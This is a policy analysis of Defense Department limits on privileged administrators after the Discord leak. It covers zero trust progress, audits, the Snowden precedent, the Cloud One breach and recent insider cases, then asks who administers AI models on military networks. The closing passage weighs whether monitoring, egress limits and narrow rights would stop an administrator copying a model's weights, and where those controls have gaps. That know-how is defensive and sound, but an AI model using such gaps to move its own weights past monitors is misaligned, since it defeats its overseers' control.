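No public evidence shows that the new limits have stopped an administrator from misusing their privileges, or that the Defense Department has fewer administrators than it had in 2023. Most official figures count completed tasks or plans. In the closest precedent, the National Security Agency promised to cut its system administrators by about 90% after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, but inspectors later concluded that it had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users.

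### How much of the zero trust programme is finished?

The latest public overall figure is from February 2025, when components had completed 14% of Target-level activities. The zero trust office calculated that figure from the plans of 58 components, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. Colonel Gary Kipe, the office's chief of staff, said the department was doing well but was "not anywhere close to being done".

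The strategy was then 28 months old, and components had 31 months left. To finish on time, they would need to complete activities about five and a half times as fast as before. This is more achievable than it sounds because the early work was largely planning and buying, and a component that installs one large set of tools may finish many activities at once.

The figure gives very little information about administrators, however. A component could have reached 15% by finishing only the 14 information-gathering activities in the NSA's first set of instructions, without taking any rights away from its administrators. The figure is also an average, so a few components might have been nearly done while most had barely started. The department has not published a breakdown by component or by network.

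Kipe's office named identity management and data tagging as particular difficulties, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025). Tagging means labelling files so that software can determine who may open them. Shortfalls in these two areas are serious because an intelligence site can turn away a maintenance technician only if it has a record of what his job is and what the file contains.

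Later statements are vaguer. In April 2025 the Air Force's zero trust staff spent eight hours briefing senior leaders on progress, but the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* gives no completion figure. Resnick's December 2025 slides repeat the deadlines but also give no completion figure. In March 2026 Jeanette Duncan, chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said that "not everybody moved out at the same rate" as her agency, MeriTalk reported. She added that DISA now had permission to speed up the move to zero trust for the defense agencies outside the military services and combatant commands.

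The 14% figure probably does not cover JWICS, the network that Teixeira used. According to a footnote in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025), the director of the zero trust office told auditors that his office's policies apply to NIPRNet and SIPRNet, and that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for zero trust on JWICS and on the networks for special access programmes. Even a figure of 100% in September 2027 might therefore not show whether anyone had limited the administrators of JWICS.

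### What the auditors examined

The inspector general's audit is the most detailed outside check of the programme so far, but it reviewed only paperwork. Congress had required each component to submit a zero trust plan by 21 October 2023, with a schedule, the purchases and funding needed, and ways to measure progress. The auditors sampled 11 of the 45 plans. These covered 15 components, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, because some plans cover more than one.

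Seven plans were complete and on time. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service and the Defense Media Activity submitted incomplete plans, and the Defense Legal Services Agency had submitted nothing by late November 2024. The most worrying explanation came from the Defense Media Activity, whose chief information officer did not know about all of the agency's IT equipment. Without that knowledge, the agency can hardly have a reliable list of who administers the equipment.

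The fourth was the National Guard Bureau, which submitted its plan 107 days late and included none of the required elements. Guard officials had assumed that the Army and Air Force would cover the Guard's systems, which sit on those services' networks. The same kind of confusion over responsibility delayed action against Teixeira. The audit does not show that his old wing is unprotected, however, and the wing's computers may well come under the Air Force's plan, which was complete. The auditors told the Bureau to work out with the two services which protections it would inherit from them. The Bureau's proposed response did not satisfy the auditors, and they left the recommendation unresolved.

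The audit covered only 11 plans, which the auditors may not have picked at random, so its results cannot support an estimate for the whole department. The auditors also did not check whether any administrator had lost a permanent account, so a component with an excellent plan could still be years behind in carrying it out.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap in a different group of systems, the Defense Department's business IT programmes, which do work such as pay and logistics. Of the 24 programmes in GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), four had no plan for zero trust by the 2027 deadline. GAO checked whether plans existed, not what administrators could do. Its November 2026 review of zero trust covers only civilian agencies.

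#### Tools and tests

DISA offers components Thunderdome, a package of zero trust tools that has been in production since February 2024. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the package covered 85 of the 91 Target-level activities in January 2025, though DISA called that number outdated in its comments on the audit. Adopting Thunderdome does not by itself complete those 85 activities, because someone still has to decide which roles exist and who gets them. Getting the package can also be difficult. The media agency said it asked DISA for the resources to use Thunderdome but did not get them.

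The most encouraging result comes from the Navy. In 2024 it reported that Flank Speed, its cloud service for e-mail and office software on the unclassified network, had met 151 of the 152 zero trust activities in security assessments. Flank Speed must therefore have met all, or all but one, of the activities that concern administrators. This shows that a large, modern system can reach the standard years early, but it is weaker evidence about old servers on SIPRNet. The score also doesn't measure how many administrators kept permanent rights, which the standard allows because it requires temporary rights only in "possible" applications.

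Running such a system is also a problem. In November 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the director of DISA, asked an audience whether anyone had operated a zero trust environment and told them it was "non-trivial". *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) also reports his view that handing one to a combatant command without building up training would not work. Stanton was describing his plans and gave no results. But his point matters for just-enough administration, because a badly trained team that keeps breaking things with narrow roles will probably go back to broad ones.

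The insider tests that Section 1537 requires would be much more informative, but the department has published no results from them. One of the offices that receive the findings will also have fewer people to judge whether components' tests were realistic. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

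### An identity system that is still a prototype

Every control on administrators relies on the computer correctly identifying each person and their current job. The formal identity programme that Congress ordered in Section 1516 of the December 2023 act was due by 20 April 2024. In 2025 the chief information officer's staff made DISA responsible for delivering a department-wide identity system, up to the secret level, by September 2027. On 6 November 2026 DISA was still asking companies to propose a prototype.

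DISA described several faults in the present system, as Mitchell reported, and most of them affect administrators:

- Its directories of users are fragmented. A technician who leaves may have accounts in several of them, and closing one does not close the rest.
- The service that lets people use their identity across the military services suffers "severe latency". If checks are slow, administrators have a reason to ask for permanent rights so that they can avoid them.
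- Older software for authorizing access cannot weigh a user's attributes as they change. It might go on treating someone as a server administrator after he has moved to a help desk.
- Some workflows cause problems with separating roles, which DISA says directly violates the rules on financial controls. An administrator might be able to approve his own requests.

This admission comes from the people who run the system, and it concerns what the administrator controls depend on. It therefore deserves more weight than a general assurance that work is going well, even though an agency that wants to replace a system has some reason to dwell on its faults.

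Companies had until 30 November to submit proposals. That leaves DISA ten months to choose one, build and test the prototype, and move users over without interrupting the systems they need. It might finish part of this work in that time. Until then, components will have to rely on their own identity systems, some of which may be better than the central one. But separate systems would make it harder to set consistent limits on an administrator who works across several components, and the prototype does not cover JWICS.

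### What happened after Snowden?

The government has tried to reduce the number of administrators on a top-secret network before. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of top-secret documents. That August the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the NSA was cutting its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%. He wanted to automate much of their work.

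The agency also began a group of reforms called Secure the Net. The Defense Department's inspector general assessed seven of them, all concerning privileged access, in an August 2016 report titled *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*. A redacted version became public the following year.

The NSA had fully or partly carried out four of the seven measures. It had planned a new way to organize system administration, assessed how many administrators it had, required two people to be present in data centers and machine rooms, and strengthened administrators' login process. But staff did not consistently lock server racks, and the stronger login process did not cover every high-risk user.

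The other three are closer to what the Defense Department is now attempting. The NSA had not fully installed the technology to oversee what privileged users did. It also had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorized to transfer data between systems.

The NSA's experience is the best evidence available on whether an organization can take privileges away from its own staff, and it should lower expectations for similar limits elsewhere. The NSA employs some of the government's best computer security experts. It had just suffered a disaster caused by an administrator, and its director had publicly committed to a numerical target. A Guard wing has less expertise and, a few years after the Discord leak, less urgency.

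The precedent may not be decisive. The inspectors looked only three years after the disclosures, and the agency may have done better since. Commercial tools for granting temporary rights have also improved, so a component can now reduce administrators' power without abolishing their jobs. Alexander's plan depended on having far fewer administrators, which is harder to achieve because someone still has to repair the servers.

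The NSA's other security measures did not catch everyone either. In the same month as the inspector general's report, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the agency and had been taking classified material home for about twenty years. He continued after 2013, while the NSA was supposedly tightening its controls.

### The breach of Cloud One

In November 2026, journalists disclosed that outside hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. The platform combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet and runs scores of applications, including some for pay, maintenance and munitions tracking. Almost everything known about the breach comes from anonymous sources, and the Air Force has declined to discuss it.

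The most important technical detail in Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (The Straits Times, 2026) comes from a single person, who said the hackers exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform where administrators create, configure and delete machines. Another source said some users had lost their administrator rights after the breach was discovered. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

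One anonymous person gave the Associated Press a calmer account, calling the breach a minor nuisance that had affected no classified or mission-critical systems. According to the AP story, carried by ABC News as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had already dealt with the threat.

The two accounts differ in tone but are compatible on most facts. The Associated Press puts the intrusion in early 2026, while two of Reuters' sources said that staff discovered it during an upgrade, within about a month of the 27 November report. If both dates are right, the break-in went unnoticed for most of the year on one of the military's largest cloud platforms, a conclusion that appears in neither account.

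The Cloud One break-in provides no direct evidence about insiders, since no source suggests that an administrator helped. It also does not show that limits on administrators failed. Nobody has reported whether the hackers used an administrator's account, or whether Cloud One's administrators held permanent or temporary rights. Revoking rights after a break-in is a normal precaution.

The episode shows that privileged access management controls only the people who come in through it. An attacker who uses a flaw to reach the control plane another way may gain much of an administrator's power without asking for approval, and an insider who knew of the flaw could do the same. The episode also disrupted work on the platform. The Straits Times reports that the Air Force paused moving applications to it, and that staff could not apply security fixes to those already there.

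In 2023, Cloud One's leaders claimed a "100% success rate" in stopping attempted intrusions. An organization that fails to notice an intrusion will still report 100%, so such claims are nearly worthless without independent testing.

### How did investigators find the later insiders?

At least three IT workers with top-secret clearances have faced charges over classified information since Teixeira's arrest. Only one worked directly for the Defense Department, so their cases are an imperfect test of its new rules, but they give some idea of how people get caught.

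The best evidence that the reaction to the leak caught anyone is the case of Abraham Lemma, a contractor who did IT work for the State Department, often at night. The FBI arrested him in August 2023. Prosecutors said that from December 2022 he had copied information from at least 85 intelligence reports, most of them about a foreign country with which he had ties, and passed some of it to that country's government. The State Department said it had found signs of his activity in a 60-day review of how it handled classified information, which it had started because of the Discord leak. But a special review is not a limit on administrators, and his alleged copying continued for almost four months after Teixeira's arrest.

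**Nathan Laatsch** was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which operates JWICS. The FBI arrested him in May 2025. According to the Justice Department, the investigation began that March with a tip that someone had e-mailed a friendly foreign government offering it secrets. An FBI agent then posed as an official of that government. Prosecutors alleged that Laatsch copied classified information by hand onto a notepad at his desk, took the notes out over about three days, and left a thumb drive of typed documents in a park in northern Virginia.

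In its announcement, the government credits the tip and does not mention any earlier alert from monitoring software. Someone in his division might know roughly what such software looks for. Writing by hand also leaves less for the software to detect, because it involves no print job or file transfer, although screen captures could still show which reports he had open.

In January 2026, the FBI arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a system administrator for a government contractor in Maryland, on a charge of illegally keeping classified documents. According to its affidavit, he searched for reports he had no need to see, pasted screenshots into a document, and printed pages that agents later found in his lunchbox and basement. The records of what he printed were useful evidence, but they did not prevent the pages from leaving the building.

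In all three cases, the government described men who read material in the ordinary way and then copied or printed it, much as Teixeira did at Otis. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they used administrator rights to bypass permissions. Removing those rights would probably have made little difference, as with Teixeira.

That pattern may be misleading. An administrator who uses his powers well can delete the records that would expose him, so those who get caught are more likely to have simply read and printed documents. Some administrators do use their powers to take documents, as Snowden did.

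### The leaks that nobody hears about

A defender of the new controls could fairly object that the public hears about their failures but not their successes. If a site blocks a curious technician from opening a report, the only record may be one line in a log. He might never try again, and the department would have no reason to announce the blocked attempt.

Serious leaks by insiders are too rare for a handful of arrests to show that the controls are failing, or for a few years without one to show that they work. Suppose the department could expect one serious leak every two years, and new controls halved that rate. Over ten years, it would expect two or three leaks instead of five. But if the controls had no effect, it would still have about a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer.

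More arrests would be just as hard to interpret. They could mean that more people were stealing secrets or that monitoring had improved.

Better evidence would have to come from things that happen often enough to count. A component could report how many permanent privileged accounts it had in 2023 and has now, how long its temporary grants last, and how many requests its approvers refuse. It could also report how many of the testers playing dishonest administrators got data out, and how long it took anyone to notice. These figures wouldn't need to name a system or describe a weakness. The department may already have most of them, and it could give them to Congress in secret if it thought publishing them would help an enemy.

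## Who administers AI models on military networks, and which rules cover them?

Most of the administrators who could copy a closed AI model from a military network probably work for commercial cloud companies. The Defense Department makes its own components responsible for limiting administrators, and those limits apply to cloud companies' staff mostly through contracts and a DISA security guide. The guide covers clouds for unclassified and secret data but not for top-secret data. The department has not disclosed which data centers run its most capable models, so more is publicly known about the rules for each part of a deployment than about who works there.

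### Which models are on which networks

In July 2025 the department hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security work, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Staff now use a web portal, GenAI.mil, for unclassified work. The portal already offered Google's Gemini when officials added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI product had first gone through months of security testing.

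The department relied on Anthropic alone for AI models on its classified networks until a contract dispute in early 2026. Anthropic wanted to exclude certain uses involving mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

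On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that the work on Maven, a military intelligence and operations platform from the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok.

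The department wants an even wider choice of AI. Its press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that have agreed to put their AI on its "Impact Level 6" and "Impact Level 7" networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Level 6 is for data up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7 is less clearly defined, because the levels in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) stop at 6. Officials seem to use it for networks above secret.

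Michael's remarks are good evidence that ChatGPT and Grok run on classified networks. The evidence for Gemini is weaker because the release shows only that Google agreed to deploy it there. The department has not published a list of the models on its top-secret networks.

### Whose machines?

The release names no data center or host for any model, and the contracts are hard to get. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes those records. But earlier company announcements show the main possibilities.

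A commercial provider can run a model in its own classified cloud. Microsoft announced in 2025 that the government had authorized its service for OpenAI's models at every US classification level. A contractor can also build a model into its own platform, which may run on someone else's cloud. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced such an arrangement for Claude at the secret level in November 2024. A provider can also install its equipment in a government data center. Google sells a version of its cloud that works without an internet connection, and in April 2025 it announced that this product could run Gemini and was authorized for secret and top-secret work. These announcements show what the companies have offered, which may differ from what the department uses in late 2026.

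The choice of hosting determines how many people outside the developer may have access to a model's weights. If Google runs Gemini on its own machines, the administrators work for Google, which can select and supervise them much as it does elsewhere. If OpenAI's model runs on Palantir's platform in a third company's cloud, host administrators at Palantir and the cloud company may have some access to the machines that hold it.

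Hosting matters less for an open model, because its developer has already published the weights, as NVIDIA has for many of its models. But if a component trains an open model further on classified reports, the new weights may reveal some of their contents, so the weights will need protection like any other classified file.

### The layers of one deployment

Suppose analysts on a secret network use a closed model through a contractor's platform, which runs in a commercial provider's classified cloud. When an analyst types a question into the application, the application sends it to the model service, the software that loads the weights into memory and computes an answer. That service runs in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs, on top of an operating system. The operating system often runs on a virtual machine, which a program called a hypervisor creates by dividing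 up a physical machine.

Each layer has its own administrators. The employers and degrees of access in the table are inferred from how companies usually divide this work, because the department has not published a breakdown for a real deployment.

| Layer | Administrators probably work for | Could they reach the weights? | Could they read prompts and outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User application | The contractor or the component | No | Yes |
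| Model service | The developer, the cloud provider or the contractor | Usually | Yes |
| Storage and keys | The provider for storage; the provider, developer or component for keys | Only with both the files and the key | The same, if the system saves them |
| Operating system and containers | The provider or the contractor | Yes | Usually |
| Hypervisor and control plane | The provider | Probably, by copying a disk or memory | Probably |
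| Building and hardware | The provider, its landlord or the government | Normally only in encrypted form | Normally not |

The application's administrators may see every question the analysts ask. On a secret network that could be very damaging, because anyone who reads the questions can learn what the military is interested in. However, the application receives only text from the model and never handles its weights.

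To an administrator of the operating system, the weights are some very large files that he can copy like any others.

The hypervisor's administrators may be able to copy the disk of the machine that runs the model, or take a snapshot of its memory, without logging in to that machine. They could then open the copy somewhere else. Some newer processors encrypt memory to keep such snapshots from being read. An administrator of the control plane could make similar copies if the cloud's management tools allow him to order them.

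Encrypting a model's stored weights has the same limit as encrypting intelligence reports, because the weights must be decrypted before the model can run. DISA's instructions for cleaning up after a data spill cover cases where someone puts a classified file on a system that is not supposed to hold it. Under those instructions, the component that rents the cloud can delete the encryption key to make the stored file unreadable, but it must also look for copies "in an unencrypted state, such as in memory of a running virtual machine". A model's weights are normally in that state while it is answering questions.

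Who runs the operating system depends on the kind of cloud service the component has bought. DISA uses the standard division into infrastructure, platform and software services. A customer that rents infrastructure installs and administers the operating system itself. A platform customer controls only its applications and perhaps some settings, and a software customer controls little beyond user settings. A closed model usually comes as a software service or as part of a platform. The component's own administrators then have no account on the machines that hold the weights, so removing their permanent rights would not affect the people who do have accounts there.

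### How far the rules for components reach

Section 1537 extends to contractors with classified access, so it should cover a Palantir engineer with a clearance who administers Maven for a component. It plausibly covers a cloud provider's administrator with a secret clearance too, because the provider is a contractor. The component would then have to apply the existing rules on monitoring and least privilege to that administrator.

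The ban on using privileged accounts for ordinary work may not cover a cloud provider's administrator. It applies to a component's systems and staff, and a provider could argue that the control plane is its own system, which the component rents. A component could answer that a cloud built only for its secret data is effectively a departmental system. Officials have not published an interpretation.

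The zero trust activities apply to a component's own cloud administrators, including those who create machines through the provider's customer portal. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) separately requires least privilege for portal credentials. A component could meet all of these requirements while the provider's staff kept permanent rights on the provider's side of the portal. The component could ask for more in its contract, but the activities themselves do not bind Microsoft or Amazon.

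### Impact levels and the provider's staff

DISA sorts cloud services into impact levels by the sensitivity of their data and sets personnel rules for each level. A standard contract clause binds providers to these rules, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* (2022). Under *239.7602-1 General* (2025), part of the department's purchasing regulations (DFARS), officials otherwise generally buy cloud services on the seller's commercial terms if those terms are lawful and meet the agency's needs.

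The table gives the January 2025 rules. Tier 1 is the lightest background investigation. Tier 3 is used for a secret clearance and Tier 5 for top secret.

| Level | Data | Provider staff with access | Minimum investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, without special controls | Any nationality | Tier 1 |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified | US citizens, nationals and other "U.S. persons", such as permanent residents | Tier 2 |
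| 5 | Controlled unclassified and unclassified national security systems | As for level 4 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 with access to customers' data |
| 6 | Classified up to secret | US citizens | Tier 3, or Tier 5 if misconduct could have government-wide effects |

GenAI.mil had approval for Impact Level 5 when it opened in December 2025, so permanent residents could help run the servers behind it. A model on SIPRNet would come under Impact Level 6.

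Level 6 also has stricter login and training rules for administrators. They must log in with the hardware token that the government uses on SIPRNet and meet the department's own training standards. At level 5, department policy calls for a similarly strong government-approved token, but DISA admitted that it was "not currently enforcing this requirement" on the people who administer providers' infrastructure. A provider could use its own token instead.

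The component that buys the service must ensure that the provider follows the national insider threat standards and Directive 504. The department's cyber defenders are also supposed to watch privileged actions in the provider's infrastructure. DISA does not explain how they would do this on a hypervisor, where desktop monitoring software may not run.

The personnel rules are weaker on temporary rights than the zero trust programme. At level 6, an administrator whose misconduct could have government-wide effects needs a Tier 5 investigation. If the provider grants rights just in time or limits them to what the task needs, the supervising administrator still needs Tier 5, but subordinates need only Tier 3. Investigations are slow and expensive, so providers have a good reason to adopt temporary rights, but the personnel rules do not require them. A provider can also comply by using thoroughly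 investigated administrators who keep full rights all year.

Citizenship requirements and background investigations restrict who can become an administrator, but not what administrators can do once they have the job. Jack Teixeira, who leaked the Discord documents, was a U.S. citizen with a top-secret clearance.

#### The 2026 edition

DISA issued a new edition of its guide on 30 June 2026. The best public account is InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), from a company that helps providers prepare for these assessments. Tier 3 is now the minimum at levels 4, 5 and 6. InfusionPoints also quotes the sentence in which DISA classes all provider personnel with access to the information systems as administrators.

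A provider can therefore no longer count only people with formal administrator titles. InfusionPoints thinks the definition could include software developers, on-call engineers, outside vendors and people who only monitor the service. The company sells help with such problems and may be reading the rule broadly. But a developer whose code automatically updates the hypervisor can do as much harm as someone who logs in to it.

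In late 2026, some administrators of level 4 and 5 clouds may still lack the background investigation that the guide requires, because providers cannot order clearances for themselves. InfusionPoints advises providers with unqualified staff to record the gap, set a date for closing it and agree on interim access with the official who authorizes the system.

#### Above secret

DISA leaves missions classified above secret to other policies. An administrator of a top-secret host would presumably need a top-secret clearance, with SCI approval if the network carries SCI, and Directive 504 would require monitoring. The department has published no comparable cloud guide for that level. It is not known whether a provider's administrators hold permanent rights there or, if they do not, who approves their requests.

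### The digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers worked through "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who took directions from them and were supposed to guard against spying and sabotage.

Microsoft had done this for nearly a decade. ProPublica reported that the company developed the system to get around a requirement that people who handle sensitive data be US citizens or permanent residents. Levels 4 and 5 have essentially the same requirement, so the affair probably concerned sensitive unclassified systems, not secret ones.

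The escort had the account and the clearance but lacked the engineer's technical knowledge. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts running it "would have no idea". Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped to devise the system, replied that audit logs and other safeguards could reveal a problem. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had monitored the sessions closely. Logs would help to reconstruct an incident, but they are less useful for preventing one if the reviewer understands the commands no better than the escort did.

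The practice also shows how much actual work can differ from what a personnel rule requires. DISA's guide of January 2025 barred foreign persons from accessing level 4 and 5 systems. Six months later, ProPublica found that Microsoft engineers in China were still directing work on the department's systems, and top Pentagon officials said they had not known about it. The engineers didn't need accounts because an American typed the commands. An assessor who checked only the citizenship of account holders would have found nothing wrong, and the same could happen on a machine that holds model weights.

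#### What changed afterward

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, and Microsoft stopped using its China-based staff for this work. In August, the department took a softer position than Hegseth, telling ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might be "an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country. Microsoft engineers in India and the European Union also worked on the department's clouds.

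In September the department changed its guide along these lines, requiring foreign staff to come from "non-adversarial countries" and escorts to be technically qualified in the system they gave access to. Providers had to log both people's identities and countries of origin, the commands and the changed settings. These requirements deal directly with Erickson's example. But they depend on companies finding enough qualified escorts, and an American who understands the system well enough to supervise the engineer could often do the repair himself.

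Congress then included a ban in the defense act of December 2025, which ProPublica described as effectively codifying the September change. Summaries of the act differ on whom it covers. According to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), it bars people physically located in certain countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, a summary for government contractors, describes a ban on citizens of countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, even under an American's supervision. Only GovWin's description would bar a Chinese citizen living in Texas, and only Nextgov's would bar an American working in Shanghai. The difference matters less on secret clouds because DISA already requires US citizenship for them.

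The June 2026 guide may have ended digital escorting at levels 4 to 6. InfusionPoints reads it as allowing escorts only for physical visits by people such as cleaners and delivery drivers. Anyone who runs commands, sees protected information or gives technical support must meet the personnel rules themselves. If DISA enforces it that way, the rule will apply to the person who decides what to do as well as the person who types the commands.

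### The right to test a provider's cloud

The rule that comes closest to covering the people who run the hypervisor is Section 1553 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023, which became law in December 2022, before the leak. It requires new contracts for commercial clouds that store or process classified data to let the department carry out threat-realistic tests of the provider's infrastructure, including the control plane and the hypervisor.

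Testers could start from an ordinary administrator's account at the cloud provider that hosts a model and try to copy the memory of the machine running the model. They could also test the control plane, which hackers reportedly reached in the Cloud One breach.

The section came too late for the award of the department's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had won earlier that month. Officials may have added the right to test since then, or may treat each new order as a new contract that the section covers. The public record contains no test result for a cloud that hosts an AI model. Even with a right to test, administrators keep the same powers until somebody finds a weakness and the provider fixes it.

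### Coverage by layer

The table shows how the rules apply to the secret-level deployment described above. "Documented" means that a published rule, or an authoritative description of one, clearly applies. "Inferred" means that it applies on a reasonable reading, and "unknown" means that public sources do not show whether it applies. On a top-secret network, every entry in the column for DISA's guide would be "unknown".

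| Layer | Section 1537 | Zero trust activities | DISA's cloud guide | Section 1553 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User application | Documented for the component's staff and contractors | Documented if the component runs it, otherwise inferred | Inferred, if the contractor sells it as a cloud service | Inferred |
| Model service | Inferred | Unknown | Documented for the provider's staff, inferred for the developer's | Inferred |
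| Storage and keys | Inferred | Documented for keys the component holds, otherwise unknown | Documented | Inferred |
| Operating system and containers | Inferred | Documented if the component runs them, otherwise unknown | Documented for the provider's staff, inferred for a contractor's | Inferred |
| Hypervisor and control plane | Inferred for monitoring and least privilege, unknown for the ban on ordinary work | Unknown | Documented | Documented for new contracts |
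| Building and hardware | Inferred for cleared staff | Unknown | Documented, with escorts for some visitors | Unknown |

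## Would the changes stop an administrator from copying a model's weights?

Most of the changes would do little or nothing to stop an administrator from copying a model's weights. The rules on paper and browsing that followed the Discord leak do not apply, because copying weights does not involve reading or printing documents. Narrow administrator rights and limits on moving data could prevent the copying, and monitoring could reveal it in time to stop it. But these measures depend on whoever hosts the model, probably a cloud company that the Defense Department's rules only partly cover. In December 2025 Congress ordered a security framework that expressly covers weights and the companies that host them, but it set no deadline for finishing the framework.

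### Hundreds of reports or one very large file

Teixeira had to read intelligence to use it as he did, and colleagues saw him reading it. An administrator could copy a model's weights without ever looking at them, so colleagues would not have that sign to notice.

The sizes are also very different. Developers rarely publish the size of their best closed models, so this example uses a round figure of a trillion parameters stored in one byte each, or one terabyte. A network link that carries one gigabit per second could copy the weights in about 2.2 hours. Printed at 3,000 characters a page, with one character for each byte, they would fill some 330 million pages and take an office printer that produces 50 pages a minute more than twelve years.

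Suppose an insider takes 500 reports of 20 pages each, roughly in line with the "hundreds" of documents that prosecutors described in Teixeira's case. Those 10,000 pages come to about 30 megabytes of text, which the same link would carry in a quarter of a second.

A limit on outgoing data could therefore protect weights well, even though it would be useless for protecting reports. Suppose a host let only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that run the model. If the model's answers are text, 10,000 analysts could still receive about 33 pages each per day. At one gigabyte a day, copying out the weights would take 1,000 days. Copying out the 500 reports would use 3% of the first day's limit.

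A partial copy of a model's weights is also much less useful than a partial leak of documents, because a model will not run on a tenth of its weights, while a single report can do serious damage. Someone who notices the copying after an hour may therefore still prevent the loss, whereas Teixeira had already read a report by the time any record of it existed.

Model weights are harder to protect than intelligence reports because administrators have to copy them to do their jobs. A technician at Otis had no good reason to read about troop movements in Ukraine, and a supervisor would have learned this by asking him. But an administrator who installs a new version of a model, backs it up or moves it to another machine copies the same terabyte of data that a thief would, so the destination would often be the only suspicious thing about a theft.

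The copy could take far less than 2.2 hours, because links inside data centers are often much faster. At 100 gigabits per second, it would take 80 seconds, and storing each parameter in half a byte would halve that time.

### What each measure would do

The table shows how each measure would likely affect an administrator's attempt to copy a closed model's weights. The administrator manages the operating system on a machine that runs the model on a secret network. He has a clearance and an approved account, and his work includes handling the weights.

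| Measure | Effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know rules | Little or none | His duties already give him access to the file |
| Top Secret Control Officers | None | The weights are on a secret network, and the register covers top-secret material |
| Limits on printing | None | Nobody prints a terabyte |
| Device detection and door inspections | Might prevent or detect | The host's building has them, and they cover storage devices as well as phones |
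| Monitoring and audit logs | Detect | They cover his layer of the system, and he cannot alter them |
| Separate accounts for ordinary work | None directly | Handling weights is privileged work |
| Just-in-time rights | Reduce the opportunity and help to detect | Somebody compares what he did with what he asked to do |
| Just-enough rights | Prevent | His role does not let him copy the weights or widen his own access |
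| Limits on transfers and removable media | Prevent | Somebody else controls the way out |

On a top-secret network, a control officer's register might cover a removable drive holding a copy of the weights, but only if officials had classified the weights as top secret.

#### Monitoring

The monitoring that Directive 504 requires is well suited to catching someone who reads files, but less so to catching someone who copies a file without opening it. The transfer itself is conspicuous, though, and a host could set an alert for any large transfer from the machines that hold weights to a destination not on an approved list.

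Someone has to respond to an alert before the copy finishes. If reviewers check the alerts each morning, a copy that starts at 10 p.m. will finish at about 12:15 a.m., and the alert will help only the investigators. It would be better for the system to hold such a transfer until a second person approves it.

The monitoring must also cover every layer from which someone could copy the weights. If a host records everything on the operating system but nothing on the hypervisor beneath it, the monitoring misses some of the people who could do the most harm.

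#### Separate accounts

Backing up or moving a model is privileged work on any sensible reading, so Section 1537's controls would not stop an administrator from doing it. They would still help keep outside hackers out of the privileged account, and a hacker may be more likely than an administrator to steal the weights.

#### Temporary and narrow rights

The time limit on just-in-time rights gives weak protection here. A two-hour session is slightly too short to copy the example model over a one-gigabit link, but copying it over a ten-gigabit link would take about 13 minutes. The reason given in the access request is more useful than the time limit, because an administrator who asked for access to install a patch has no reason to move a terabyte.

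Just-enough rights are the most promising of the reforms. A host could let one administrator patch the machine, make another responsible for installing new versions of the model, and let only the model service open the weights. No single administrator could then copy the weights in the course of his own work. But patching often requires full control of the machine, so other protections are also needed, such as keys that a separate team holds.

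The cloud provider's staff would need narrow roles too, and the zero trust activities do not bind the provider.

#### Control of the way out

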